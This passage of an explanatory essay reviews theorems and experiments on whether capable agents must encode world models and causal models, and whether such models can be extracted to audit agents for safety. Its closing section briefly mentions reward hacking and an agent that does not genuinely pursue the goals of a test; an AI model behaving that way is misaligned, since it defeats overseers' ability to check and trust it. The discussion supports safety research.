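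They then varied the width and depth of the agents' networks. Agents with higher returns had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. This correlation does not show that a better model caused the better performance, because a larger network may produce better Q-values, which would improve both the agent's behaviour and the extracted model.

In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, Letcher and colleagues compared an agent trained on positions with one trained on speeds. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. But the errors the models appear to share may instead come from the extraction procedure or from something else the agents'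 training had in common.

The method applies only to agents that learn Q-values and observe the full state, and the paper's experiments do not include very large finite environments. It is still closer to how people train agents than the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because it uses ordinary rewards instead of long either-or goals and the agents in the experiments were model-free.

### Causal models

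*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a related theorem about agents that keep making good decisions after many changes to their environment. These agents' decisions determine an approximate causal model, that is, a model of which variables affect which others and what would happen if something outside the system changed one of them.

Their proof also relies on finding a switching point. Suppose a drug helps infected patients as much as it harms uninfected ones, and exposure to a germ causes an infection 80% of the time. A doctor should then give the drug when the chance of infection is above 50%. In a ward where a share q of the patients have been exposed and doctors have cured all the others, the chance that a patient has an infection is 0.8q, so giving the drug becomes the better choice when q passes 0.625. If we see a good doctor switch at that point,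 we can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 80%. If exposure did not cause infections, changing q in this way would lead to a different switching point.

The theorem assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable, and with mixtures of such changes, and that it receives information about what has changed. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the causal model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so it covers a system that diagnoses patients from their records but not an agent that moves through a maze. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this last assumption.

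An agent needs to know more to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in the same one. Suppose the temperature and a thermometer reading are both part of the state and always change together. An agent can plan well if it can predict both, without encoding which causes the other. If someone then holds a match to the thermometer, the agent needs to know that the reading will rise but the room will not get warmer. Richens and colleagues used this kind of argument in 2025 to show that agents in the earlier theorem need causal knowledge that agents in the later one do not.

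The two theorems describe what must be true of a capable agent, but neither implies that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt themselves note that if the training data do not contain enough information to identify the causal model, the agent can't learn the model and won't be able to adapt.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970. As Richens and Everitt explain, it shows only that there is an optimal controller whose action is a fixed function of the system's state. This is much weaker than what people often take the theorem to mean, which is that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it.

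That function can be trivial. If the best way to protect a greenhouse is to leave the heater on all winter, a heater that is stuck on is an optimal controller. Its action is a constant function of the temperature, but nobody would expect it to contain a model of the greenhouse.

The newer theorems avoid this by requiring success at many goals or in many changed environments, where no single fixed response would be good enough. They also differ from the classic decision theory results associated with Leonard Savage, which show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves as if it had certain beliefs, though those beliefs may be entirely false. Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent is competent, so they recover an approximation of the real environment.

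### Does the agent have the model, and does it use it?

Suppose a programmer writes a table for the robot at the stiff door, with "right" for k = 0, 1 and 2 and "left" for every higher k. Counting the "right" entries and dividing by ten gives 0.3, so in the theorem's sense the table contains the probability that the door will open. But the robot cannot use that probability for another purpose, such as deciding whether to push the door or climb through a window. Only someone who knows that the table is correct and how to interpret it can do that.

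Harwood and colleagues' result shows how much the information conveyed by a policy depends on what the observer knows. An agent that chooses the same action in every state conveys as many bits as one with a complicated policy, as long as the observer knows the policy is optimal. Much of the information comes from knowing that the agent succeeds, and the policy itself might be no more elaborate than the broken heater's.

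Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves the existence of a model in the policy, "not its specific use", and they make no claims about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. They conclude that a capable agent's activations must encode the model, since the policy is a function of the activations. But this is true only of the activations for many goals taken together. While the agent pursues one goal, its activations need to contain only enough information to choose the next action. The rest can stay in the weights until another goal requires it. A linear probe applied at a single moment might therefore fail to find a transition model even in an agent that satisfies the theorem.

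The theorem also does not determine how the agent is organised internally. A reader's comment on the online post *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* argues that for any agent with a separate model and planner, there is another agent without that separation that arrives at the same plan. If so, behaviour can show that an agent as a whole carries the information, but behaviour alone can never show that a distinct component works as a model.

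An agent may also encode more than its choices reveal. It could have an accurate model but plan badly with it. It would then fail many goals, and the theorem would not apply. Probes might still find the model, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

In a footnote, Richens and colleagues raise a doubt about interventions, which seem to be the way to find out whether an agent uses a model. Researchers who change a representation and expect the agent to adapt sensibly are assuming that it acts well after such changes. By the theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent that acts well after a wide enough range of changes must already have a causal model. Using sensible adaptation to prove that an agent has a model therefore risks assuming the conclusion.

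The objection is right about definitions that only require the agent to respond consistently. It is weaker against an experiment whose result could have gone the other way. For example, editing the Sokoban agent's plan redirected the agent, but similar edits to the Craftax agent did not. Researchers still need to assume what a sensible response would look like. If the agent does not respond that way, they cannot immediately tell whether it lacks a model or has one that it uses differently.

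### Extracting models for safety

Richens and colleagues hope their result will help make AI systems safer. Several proposals for checking an agent's plans in advance require an accurate model of its environment, and people may be unable to build one for domains where the agent knows more than they do. The theorem suggests that people could instead extract the model from the agent itself. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, which is when the researchers expect problems such as reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) to matter most. Letcher and colleagues likewise suggest that extracted models could help people audit agents before giving them new purposes.

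This is still a long way off. An environment with just 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and the method requires giving the agent a series of goals for each one. It also requires a complete list of the states, which nobody has for a hospital or a city. Richens and colleagues accept that the method needs more scalable algorithms.

A safety check would also depend on the agent pursuing the goals in the test. If it chose its first moves for some other reason, the method would still produce a set of probabilities, but the theorem would no longer guarantee their accuracy, because the guarantee requires the agent to be competent at these particular goals. To measure that competence directly, the researchers in the 20-state experiment compared each agent's chance of success with the best achievable chance, which they could calculate only because they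 already had the true transition probabilities.
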